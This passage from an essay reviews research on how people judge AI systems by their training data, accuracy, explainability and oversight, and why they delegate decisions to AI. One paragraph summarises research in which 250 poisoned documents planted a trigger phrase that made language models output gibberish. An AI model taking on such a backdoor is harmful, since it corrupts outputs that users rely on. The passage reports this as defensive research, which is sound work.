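People who care about the data don't always understand it. Jin and colleagues showed participants a graph of the outcomes in the training data, and some misread the graph even after a researcher explained it.

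*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) tested whether information about training makes people trust an AI more. In the study, 320 people rated two decisions, one about a customer's meal plan and one about a prison sentence, which an AI either made or helped a person make. Some descriptions promised information about where the training data came from, how much there was, how much data the developers had used for testing, and how accurate the model was. Others said none of this would be available. Average trust was 2.4 out of 4 with the promise and 2.0 without it.

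The questionnaire probably accounts for some of that gap. One of its four questions about trust asked whether the decision maker needed more information about the AI's training and testing, and people who had just read that there would be none were likely to say yes. But the promise also raised ratings of the AI's technical competence from 2.2 to 2.6, on questions that didn't mention training.

The participants never saw the information, so they were responding to openness, not to the amount of data. A promise to publish these details would have brought a developer the same benefit even if it later revealed that it had used fifty cases. One participant who read that there would be no information suspected the developers of hiding something.

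No published experiment seems to vary only the number of training cases. Researchers could run one by telling people that the same AI learned from 100, 10,000 or a million cases, while keeping everything else the same, including its stated accuracy. Until then, it is unclear how much people care about the number itself. They may care very little once they know the AI's accuracy. One of the Vancouver participants said of a medical prediction, "I just know the accuracy and that'll be fine."

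### Do people notice bad data?

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) kept the number of cases the same and varied the quality of the labels. They told 430 people that an AI that recognizes emotions in faces had learned from nearly 10,000 images labeled by volunteers, then showed them a sample of the images. Some participants saw accurate labels, while others saw a sample with half the faces labeled incorrectly (Penn State, *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*).

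People who saw accurate labels found the training data more credible, and those who found it more credible trusted the AI more. But credible training data no longer increased trust when the AI's own results looked biased, as they did for participants who saw it identify the emotions of two white people correctly and those of two Black people incorrectly. These participants' emotional connection with the system and their desire to use it again did not fall.

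The participants had good reason to react to four cases, even against a dataset of 10,000. If the AI were wrong 15% of the time for everyone, the chance of it getting both Black people wrong and both white people right would be 0.15² × 0.85², or about 1.6%.

It is easier to spot a smiling face labeled "sad" than to notice which people are missing from a dataset, or that race and emotion are correlated in it. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang, reports three further experiments on this with 769 people. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, participants in one experiment saw training images in which the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. Another experiment used only white faces. An AI trained on the first set could learn to treat race as a sign of happiness, and one trained on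 the second would have no Black faces to learn from.

Most participants did not notice bias in the training data, but did notice it when the AI made more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to see a problem, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People may therefore be better at spotting data that portray their own group negatively than data that leave a group out.

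Written explanations may work better than samples. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) gave people short answers to questions about how developers had collected the training data, which groups it covered and what problems it might have. Of the 17 people they interviewed, nine hadn't known that such systems could be unfair, and one assumed a computer program would be fair because computers are accurate. After seeing the explanations, 16 of the 17 felt such information could affect their trust. In a second study, 27 people said the information was particularly important for high-stakes systems.

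These are people's own accounts of how they would react, so they don't show that anyone would make better decisions. The explanations also pointed out possible problems, whereas participants in the face experiments had to find them for themselves. One machine learning expert worried that users would complain about any system with a list of known issues, even if the system was fair. If that happened, users would trust developers who admitted their data's faults less than developers who kept quiet.

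People may also trust data more when they helped to produce it. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang, 2021), 35 people labeled images to train four supposed driving assistants. For one assistant, they decided which objects mattered and drew a box around each. When asked which assistant they would trust most in a self-driving car, 51% chose this assistant over the other three and a ready-trained one.

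Precise labels do make better training data, so this preference isn't foolish. But the training was a mock exercise, and participants rated the assistants without seeing them drive. A company could use the same exercise to win trust in a car that was no safer.

### The fear of being an exception

Patients may doubt that an AI will suit them even if they accept that it has learned from plenty of accurately labeled cases. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the concern that an AI is less able than a human to account for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, this concern helped explain why people were less willing to use medical care from an AI and would pay less for it.

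People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted the AI more. This effect disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human's decision, or when participants were thinking about care for someone else. The last result suggests that the fear has little to do with statistics, because an AI that did badly with unusual people would be a problem for other patients too.

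The fear is also not strong enough to make people refuse a better AI. In three of the experiments, which gave accuracy figures for both providers, people preferred the human when the two were equally accurate. When the AI was more accurate, they preferred it on average, though less strongly than they preferred a more accurate human to a less accurate one. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, a reply to critics, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) say that people weigh whether a provider is human or AI against its other qualities.

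*Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports that 47% of American respondents chose an AI clinic and 53% a human doctor. When their doctor told them that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. When the clinic promised to listen carefully to the patient, with a 45-minute interview about matters such as lifestyle and values, the odds rose by 27%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 56%. The promise seems to have reassured people, although it did not change the cases the AI had learned from.

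Patients and doctors express similar fears in interviews. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, most of the 36 patients doubted that an AI could provide care that met their own needs, preferences and values. *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, a systematic review, found that staff were unsure whether AI could handle unexpected or unique cases.

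One woman in the Vancouver interviews had a more specific version of the fear. She had learned in a class that many studies aren't done on women, even though diabetes affects women and men differently. She wanted to know whether the research behind her predicted risk was mostly done on another group. Someone could check this worry, unlike a general feeling of being special.

### How much do more cases help?

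With too few cases, a training program can't tell real patterns from coincidences. Suppose the assistant has only ten invoices to learn from, five of them wrong. Each invoice has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether its number is odd, and each detail is equally likely to be yes or no. The chance that a particular detail is "yes" for all the wrong invoices and "no" for all the correct ones is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 details matches perfectly is

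1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 62%.

An assistant that relied on such a detail would get all ten training invoices right but do no better than a coin flip on new ones. This is called overfitting. With twenty invoices, the chance of a perfect match falls to about one in a thousand, so adding a few cases can make a big difference when there are few to begin with.

As the number of cases grows, errors tend to fall more and more slowly. Researchers often describe this with a learning curve:

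error(n) = e + a/nᵇ.

Here n is the number of training cases. The first term, e, is the error that would remain even with unlimited cases of the same kind, for example because some invoices are illegible. The second term is the error that more cases can remove. The coefficient a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks. Suppose e is 0.05, a is 1 and b is 0.5. With 100 cases, the error is 0.05 + 1/√100, or 15%. With 10,000 cases, it is 0.05 + 1/√10,000, or 6%.

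| Training cases | Error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% |

These values are invented, but accuracy typically levels off in this way as the number of training cases grows. Going from 100 to 10,000 cases prevents nine errors in every hundred invoices, while going from 10,000 to a million prevents less than one. Someone who prefers the AI trained on a million cases to the one trained on 10,000 is right, but only by that small margin.

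The same number of cases can also lead to very different error rates on different tasks. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.5, an assistant trained on 10,000 invoices would have an error of 15%, the same as the table shows for 100 invoices. The café owner can't know b, so she can't judge the assistant's accuracy from the number of cases alone.

### Small groups in large datasets

Now suppose that only 1% of the 10,000 training invoices are handwritten. If nothing the assistant learns from printed invoices helps it with handwritten ones, it has in effect learned to read handwritten invoices from 100 cases. Its error is then 15% on handwritten invoices and about 6% on printed ones. If it is tested on the same mix, its overall error is

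0.99 × 6% + 0.01 × 15% = 6.1%.

The developer could honestly advertise an accuracy of about 94%, while a café that received only handwritten bills would get 85%. To bring the error on handwritten invoices down to 6%, the developer would need 10,000 of them. Because only 1% of invoices are handwritten, getting that many through general collection would take a million invoices, so it would be much cheaper to seek out handwritten ones.

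In practice, some of what the assistant learns from printed invoices will probably help with handwritten ones, since the sums work the same way on both. If ten printed invoices were as useful as one handwritten invoice, the 9,900 printed ones would count as another 990 handwritten ones, and the error on handwritten invoices would be about 8%. The error on a small group therefore depends on how much the group differs from the rest of the training data, as well as on its size.

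People have reason to ask whether an AI has learned from enough cases like theirs, as with the Norwegian patients and staff who said they would trust an AI more if it had learned from Norwegian data. But it is hard to decide which cases count as similar. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰), so a dataset of 10,000 patients covers less than 1% of the combinations. Most patients would have no exact match in the data, but the AI can still be right about most of them because most differences between people don't affect the diagnosis.

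Information that never gets into the records is a harder problem. *Lost in digitalization* argues that data-driven medicine can systematically disregard a patient's psychological makeup, behavior and preferences, and that this can harm individuals without discriminating against any group. Collecting more cases wouldn't help, because the new records would have the same gaps. In the learning curve, missing information raises e, the error that no number of cases can remove. A doctor can fill some of these gaps by asking the patient questions, and so can a chatbot designed to ask them.

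### When the number of cases misleads

Many current AI systems need few examples of a new task because they have already learned from other data. Developers first train a model on a large and varied collection of data, which is called pretraining, and then train it further on the new task. A pretrained model can already recognise words, dates and prices before it is trained on any invoices, so it has less left to learn. This lowers *a* in the learning curve. If pretraining reduced *a* from 1 to 0.1, then 100 invoices would bring the error down to 0.05 + 0.1/√100, or 6%, which took 10,000 invoices without pretraining.

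Pretraining can help even when the earlier data look nothing like the task. In *Nature* in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They had pretrained it on millions of artificial tables, and it outperformed earlier methods on real datasets with up to 10,000 cases.

A person who rejects a pretrained system because it saw only 100 examples of the task may be turning down a good one. But pretraining doesn't remove the worry about rare kinds of cases. If handwritten invoices are as rare in the pretraining data as in the developer's own collection, the model may still read them badly. Users will also find this harder to check, because a large language model's pretraining data are too vast for anyone to read through, and companies often keep them private.

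More data can also fail to help because the labels are wrong. Suppose the clerk marks a share r of the invoices wrongly, at random. The mistakes partly cancel out, and as a rough guide the assistant needs

1/(1 − 2r)²

times as many invoices to learn as well as it would from perfect labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it needs about 1.6 times as many, and if 40% are wrong, it needs 25 times as many. If half are wrong, the labels contain no information and no number of invoices is enough.

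Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a clerk's habit of overlooking one kind of double billing, are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. Training the AI on more invoices from the same clerk only reinforces them.

A few harmful cases can also affect a model trained on a huge dataset. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase. The same number worked on the smallest and largest models they tested, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much text.

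A test on relevant cases avoids all these difficulties because it measures the error directly, without anyone having to guess a, b or e. Epic's first sepsis model did much better at some sites than at others, but it had learned from the same number of cases wherever it was used, so a patient could not have used that number to judge how well it worked at their site.

Cases that are rare in training data are usually rare in test data too. If 1% of 1,000 test invoices are handwritten, there are only ten, and a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%. When nobody has properly tested a system on cases like the user's, the number of such cases in its training data is still useful evidence. A very low number is a good reason for caution, unless pretraining has given the system another way to learn what it needs.

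### Rare diseases and silent patients

*Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence* points out that medical AI needs data to become safer and more trustworthy, and that rare conditions don't provide much. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, the records of a million people will contain about ten patients with it. With the values in the table, a system trained on ten cases would be wrong 37% of the time.

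Hospitals can pool their records, and developers can start from a pretrained model. Developers can also design the system to flag patients who look very different from those in its training data and refer them to a specialist. The system will miss some of these patients, but flagging addresses the fear of being an exception more directly than training on many more ordinary cases would.

Even if an AI has learned from few cases, a human wouldn't necessarily do better. A family doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 30 years will have about 130,000 consultations, many of them with the same people, and may never see someone with a particular rare disease. An AI that has learned from ten cases of it might still be worth consulting for a patient whose only alternative is that doctor, but probably not for one who can reach a specialist center.

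Relevant data are even scarcer when the right answer depends on one person's values. If a patient can no longer communicate, someone else may have to say whether the patient would want doctors to try to restart their heart. Records of what thousands of other patients chose can show which choices are common, but this patient may have wanted something else.

In workshops in Singapore, described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people aged 41 to 68 taught an AI agent their preferences so that it could act as their proxy. They considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The agent used GPT-4o, a pretrained language model from OpenAI, so it needed only a little information from each person. It agreed with them on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misrepresented patients'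 wishes in about a third of cases.

The two figures come from different people and different questions, so they don't show that the AI is the better proxy. Many people would want resuscitation after a treatable infection but refuse it in the last weeks of their lives. A program that knew nothing about the individual could get a fair number of answers right by assuming this. To show that the training helped, researchers would have to compare the AI with such a program.

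The participants could also still say what they wanted. Once a patient can't, nobody can check the agent's decision with them, and preferences they gave years earlier may be out of date. Some participants wanted the AI only to help them think through their wishes, while others would let it act as a proxy if a human approved its decisions.

Even so, six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. If they lose the ability to speak for themselves, the decision may fall to a public guardian who has never met them.

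## When accuracy, openness and training data compete, which counts most?

In experiments that force people to choose between medical AIs, a big difference in accuracy usually counts for more than better training data or official approval. But when every AI is at least as good as a doctor, people care more about getting an explanation and having a doctor take responsibility. For decisions about jobs, loans and places in rehabilitation programs, people are fairly evenly split on whether accuracy or openness matters more.

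### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of options with randomly chosen features and pick the one they prefer. Suppose a researcher offers the café owner two invoice assistants. One is 95% accurate, gives no reasons and learned from wholesalers' invoices. The other is 85% accurate, explains each decision and learned from invoices like hers. The researcher can't tell from her choice alone which of the three differences mattered. But if thousands of owners choose between random pairs, the researcher can isolate the effect of each feature, because differences in the other features average out.

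The main result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance of choosing an option when one feature changes. For explanations, it would be

AMCE = (share of explaining assistants that people choose) − (share of non-explaining assistants that people choose).

If people choose 60% of the assistants that explain themselves and 40% of those that don't, the AMCE is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. This is an average over all the other features and all the participants, so it doesn't show how people would react to a particular combination of features. An effect of zero could mean that half the participants like a feature and half dislike it.

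### Choosing a visit for a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits, for a total of 36,000 visits, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

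| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
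| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American medical center | No Mayo certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No local certification | +7.8 |
| Disproportionately white, male and wealthy training data | No information about the data | No significant change |

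An effect of 18.4 points means that when only one of the two visits included a clinician, people chose that visit about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if a clinician's involvement made no difference to them.

The trust ratings followed the same pattern, with one exception. Whether the AI performed as well as a general practitioner and whether a clinician was present had about the same effect on people's choices, but the AI's performance raised their trust in the diagnosis more. Some people may want a clinician there for reasons other than trust, such as having someone to talk to, a common concern among the Norwegian patients.

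Local certification had the smallest effect of the three kinds of approval. It may still be the most relevant to a patient, given how differently Epic's sepsis model performed between hospitals.

### Admitting to biased data

Participants were no less likely to choose an AI with disproportionately white, male and wealthy training data than one with no information about its data. They did take the data into account, since they preferred representative data to either by about 12 points. They may have assumed that something was wrong with undisclosed data. Or the bias may have put them off while the openness about it reassured them, with the two effects cancelling out.

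The result could also be an average of opposite reactions from white men, who thought the data suited them, and other people, who thought it didn't. But Bracic and colleagues found no significant differences between women's and men's preferences, which is evidence against a split by sex.

A developer with skewed data therefore seems to lose little by admitting it rather than staying silent. This partly allays the fear of the machine learning expert who thought users would punish honest developers. But the incentive to be honest is weak, because admitting to skewed data didn't gain anything either. Only developers with representative data would benefit from disclosure.

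### Why the starting point matters

The effect of 32.5 points for an AI better than a specialist is nearly three times the effect of FDA approval. But it measures the difference from an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly use. If the alternative is an AI as good as a general practitioner, the gain from above-specialist performance is

32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points.

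That is less than the effect of a clinician's presence and only slightly more than the effect of representative data. If the alternative is already as good as a specialist, the gain falls to 7.7 points, about the same as the gain from a local hospital's certificate. Accuracy can therefore rank first or near the bottom, depending on the range of options.

A Danish experiment used a narrower range of performance. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose between hospital AI systems that were all at least as good as a physician. A physician's responsibility for the final decision had 46.8% of the weight in people's choices, explainability 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%.

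Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have mattered more if they had included an AI worse than a physician. They left this option out because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce such an AI. Their result suggests that once an AI is good enough, many people would rather have an explanation than more accuracy.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish questionnaire for Singapore and got a similar ranking from 596 people. Responsibility had 31.5% of the weight, explainability 27.7% and the quality of the AI's suggestions about 9%. The Danish and Singaporean surveys offered different options from the American one, which could explain why Americans appear to care more about accuracy, without any difference in culture.

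### What patients want on the label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients care how a developer has validated an AI. They asked 340 American patients to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch and phone app for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often very fast heart rhythm. The patients compared 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

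| Change to the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Adding oversight by a healthcare provider | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Adding the AI's benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, instead of unless they opt out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
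| Adding an expert endorsement | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | No significant change | No significant change |

The first four effects are too close together to rank with much confidence, but external validation clearly had a much smaller effect. The level of performance affected trust about six times as much as the kind of validation. In a second experiment, in which patients rated labels one at a time, external validation had no detectable effect on trust or willingness to use the device.

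Patients seem to accept a performance figure without questioning it, which would have misled them about Epic's first sepsis model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that validation may be too abstract for patients to connect with their care. Phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may also have reassured patients that someone had already taken care of validation, especially as their doctor had supposedly recommended the device.

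The effect of performance information also depends on who reads it. High performance raised willingness to use the device by 21 points among patients who were good at reading health information, but by 8 points among the others. Most of the patients had a university degree, so the average effect of high performance may be smaller among the general public. Oversight by a healthcare provider mattered more to older patients, with an effect of 30 points among those aged 55 or over and about 13 points among younger patients.

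### Giving up accuracy for an explanation

Neither of these American experiments varied whether the AI could explain its answers. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of attitudes to explainability, with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants generally rated explainability as more than moderately important, whether the AI was 60% or 90% accurate. It mattered more to them when the stakes were high, as with a vaccine for a deadly flu instead of a mild one, and when resources were scarce.

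In two of the studies, people who had to trade explainability against accuracy favored accuracy on average. They moved a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that was "not at all explainable" and a "completely explainable" AI that was "not at all accurate". Zero meant no preference, and negative numbers favored accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 among 1,344 people in a sample that matched the American population by age, race and gender.

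These averages show a real but modest preference for accuracy. Both are about a quarter of a standard deviation from zero, so many answers probably favored explainability.

High stakes moved the average a further 0.42 towards accuracy in the first study and 0.28 in the second. Scarcity moved it by 0.30 and 0.15 respectively. In the second study, each person saw only one level of stakes and scarcity, and the effects were very small relative to the spread of answers.

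High stakes made people value explanations more, but also made them more willing to give them up for accuracy. This can happen when higher stakes raise the value of accuracy more than the value of explanations. Under the delegation rule, ten extra percentage points of accuracy are worth L × 0.10 per decision. For the café owner, that is $10 per invoice if an error costs $100, and $100 if an error costs $1,000. If she values an explanation at $20, she should choose the explanation in the first case and the accuracy in the second. An explanation that helped her catch errors would also become more valuable as errors became more expensive, but explanations have seldom helped people do that.

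The slider may have favored accuracy because one end of it was an AI that is "not at all accurate", which hardly anyone would want however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues also warn that their definition of accuracy emphasized mistakes, which may have made people value accuracy more.

### Outside medicine

More realistic options produced a different result. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were deploying it in an organisation. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85%, and a non-transparent one with 95%. Each participant chose for one setting: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders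 for rehabilitation.

On a scale from 1 for the most transparent system to 3 for the most accurate, the average choice was 1.99. Overall, choices therefore didn't favor accuracy, although the most transparent system would make 25 errors in every 100 cases and the most accurate one only five.

Medicine was the exception, with the odds of leaning towards accuracy about 1.9 times as high as in hiring or lending, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. The researchers' statistical model implies that if people saw error rates and didn't have to justify their choice, about 41% would choose the most accurate system for medicine and 27% would choose it for hiring.

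Describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate had no significant effect on the choice. Personality seemed to matter more. People inclined to trust technology tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring how it works tended to choose transparency. But participants answered the personality questions after choosing, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

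Participants in British citizens' juries also distinguished medicine from other fields. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, 86% to 92% of them preferred the more accurate system in healthcare, but preferences were the opposite in fields such as criminal justice. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may not expect to understand a medical explanation or to be able to act on it. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can use an explanation to argue that the decision was unfair.

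Some medical evidence, however, favors explainability over accuracy. Toh and colleagues cite a survey of more than 13,800 hospital patients in 43 countries, in which about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was less accurate. In a dermatology experiment cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explainability had 26.6% of the weight in patients' choices and accuracy had 20.6%. Patients who had used AI before favored explainability even more.

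Accuracy clearly counted more in an American experiment on welfare applications, but there the alternative was speed. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, 800 people chose between AI programs that shortened the wait for a decision but could wrongly reject more applicants. Among those who answered from their own point of view, the increase in wrongful rejections influenced their choices about four times as much as the time saved.

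### One average, three groups

An experiment on breast cancer screening shows that an average can hide large differences. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians, nearly all of them women, to choose between screening programs that used AI. In every program the AI was more accurate than at least 75% of radiologists, and in some it was more accurate than all of them.

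The researchers' statistical model gives each feature a number for how much it adds to a program's appeal or takes away from it. Each extra 1% of radiologists that the AI outperformed added 0.022. Dividing the other numbers by 0.022 converts them into the same unit:

- Replacing one of two human readers with AI took away 0.300, so the AI would have to outperform another 14% of radiologists to make up for it.
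- Training data that represented half of women instead of all of them took away 0.231, equivalent to about 10% of radiologists.
- Ownership by a profit-making international company, instead of the Australian Department of Health, took away 0.840, equivalent to about 38%.
- Using AI with no human readers took away 1.153, equivalent to about 52%.

An AI that already outperforms 75% of radiologists can improve by at most 25 percentage points on this scale. On average, even that improvement would not make up for removing the human readers or for foreign ownership. The ownership result supports Lee and See's view that people judge a system by its purpose as well as its performance, since the owner affects whose interests the system serves.

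But these averages combine people with very different views. Pearce and colleagues identified three groups. For 40% of participants, accuracy mattered most, and they showed no statistically significant aversion to a program with no human readers. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and the remaining 18% were concerned about it. A screening service that followed the average would probably disappoint the first two groups.

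The choice could also affect people's health. Pearce and colleagues estimated that introducing AI in a way that conflicts with community preferences could reduce participation in screening by up to 22%. An AI that detects more cancers per thousand mammograms could then detect fewer in total, because fewer women would be screened.

### Do accuracy and openness have to conflict?

A more accurate AI isn't always harder to understand, although the trade-off experiments present it that way. If Rudin is right that readable models can usually match complicated ones on data made up of facts and figures, a bank that accepts an unreadable credit model may be giving up openness without gaining accuracy. Ploug and colleagues think the conflict is real for current medical AI, but accept that new designs could remove it.

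For images and free text, where readable models are weakest, developers can sometimes add explanations to a complicated model without making its predictions less accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a test with 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy was 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. But only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Explanations of this kind don't make the whole model readable, so they offer less openness than Rudin wants.

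People who say they would give up an explanation for accuracy may therefore not always have to make that choice. A hospital should first find out whether an equally accurate system that provides explanations is available. The experiments become relevant if it isn't.

### If the accuracy figure might be wrong

In most of these experiments, participants could not check the stated accuracy and had no reason in the scenario to doubt it. That favors accuracy over the other conditions, because much of the value of inspection, certification and knowledge of the training data comes from showing whether that accuracy figure is right.

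Suppose the café owner can choose between an opaque assistant with a stated accuracy of 95% and a readable one that she knows to be 85% accurate on her invoices. If the 95% figure holds for her invoices, she should choose the opaque assistant. But suppose there is a chance q that it doesn't, for instance because the assistant has hardly seen any handwritten bills, and that its accuracy would then be only 65%. Its expected accuracy is

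0.95(1 − q) + 0.65q = 0.95 − 0.30q.

This falls below 85% if q is more than one third. She could therefore care only about accuracy and still choose the assistant with the lower figure.

In the rash experiment, FDA approval and representative data each made participants more likely to choose a visit, even though they already knew how the AI compared with doctors. They may not have fully believed the comparison, or may have worried that it wouldn't hold for people like them. They may also have valued fairness for its own sake. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, participants were willing to give up some accuracy for more equal outcomes between groups, though the researchers doubted whether everyone had understood the percentages.

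The participants' choices were also hypothetical, and a short list gave them all the relevant facts. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients rarely receive information about an AI's performance, training data or certification. A patient with a real rash may know only whether a clinician is present.

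## Do people delegate only to AI they trust?

People do not delegate only to AI they trust. In experiments, some people hand hard decisions to an AI they know almost nothing about, while others make decisions themselves even after hearing that the AI does better. Trust makes delegation more likely, but people also delegate to save effort or escape responsibility, and some of their trust seems to come from using the AI.

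The claim that people delegate only to AI they trust is worth testing only if trusting an AI includes expecting it to do well. If trust meant only being willing to hand over a decision, the claim would be true by definition. People who delegate without expecting the AI to do well show that trust isn't necessary. Trust also isn't enough when people expect the AI to do well but still make the decision themselves.

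### Handing a moral choice to a machine

People usually tell researchers that they don't want AI to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested what people do when the decision is their own. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net, which would protect one child, and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out about one choice in ten. Instead of choosing, some participants could pass the decision to an AI, and others could pass it to another participant. Those who passed it on would never learn which charity got the money.

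The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked, how good it was or what data it had learned from, so the AI met none of the three conditions people set in surveys. Yet in one experiment with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could delegate to the AI and 6.75% when they could delegate to a person. In a second experiment with 4,843 Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

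Most people still decided for themselves, but those who chose the AI may have trusted it. Of the 68 students who chose the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, while only one of the 27 who chose a person gave that reason. Those who favored the AI had no evidence that it would decide better. It imitated other people in the experiment, because the researchers had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves.

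The second experiment suggests that some of the belief came from wanting to delegate. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could use the AI rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Among people who could only use a person, the rating of AI was 2.47 whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech assigned people to these groups at random, so they conclude that some participants talked themselves into a better opinion of the AI to justify using it.

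The difference in ratings is small, and participants gave the ratings after deciding, so their better opinion of the AI may have formed too late to cause any delegation. The experiment shows people trusting an AI without evidence, though some of that trust looks like an excuse. It is therefore not a clear example of people delegating without trust.

The participants also had nothing to lose. If the AI chose badly, children they would never meet would suffer the consequences. People may need less trust to delegate to an AI when someone else bears the risk.

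### How responsibility shifts

Suppose the café owner has to cut the hours of one of her two waiters. She could shift the responsibility in four steps:

1. She faces a choice that will hurt someone either way, and she would have to answer for it.
2. She asks her AI assistant to choose, which puts another decision-maker between her and the result.
3. She needs a reason other than avoiding the choice. It is hard to check how well an AI chooses between waiters, so she can tell herself that it will be fairer than she would be.
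4. She feels less responsible, and the waiter may blame her less.

Hüholt and Szech's results fit most of these steps. In their second experiment, 17% of people who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. People who delegated felt less responsible, and the difference was larger when they had used the AI. It isn't clear whether delegating reduced their sense of responsibility or people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

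The evidence is mixed on how others judge people who delegate to a machine. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people received less punishment for a bad result if they had delegated to a machine instead of a person. But in a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine.

Blame can be added to the delegation rule. Suppose the café owner hires a manager to handle the invoices. Let bH be the cost to him of being blamed for his own error, and bAI the cost of being blamed for an error by the AI after he delegates. If he also cares about the café's losses, he will delegate when

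L(pAI − pH) + c + bH(1 − pH) − bAI(1 − pAI) > 0.

Suppose, as in the earlier example with $1,000 errors, that he is right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, so that delegating loses $40 per invoice before counting blame. If blame costs him $500 for each of his own errors and $100 for each of the AI's, the last two terms add 500 × 0.20 − 100 × 0.25 = $75. Delegating now gains him $35 per invoice, although the café still loses money.

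### When people want an inaccurate machine

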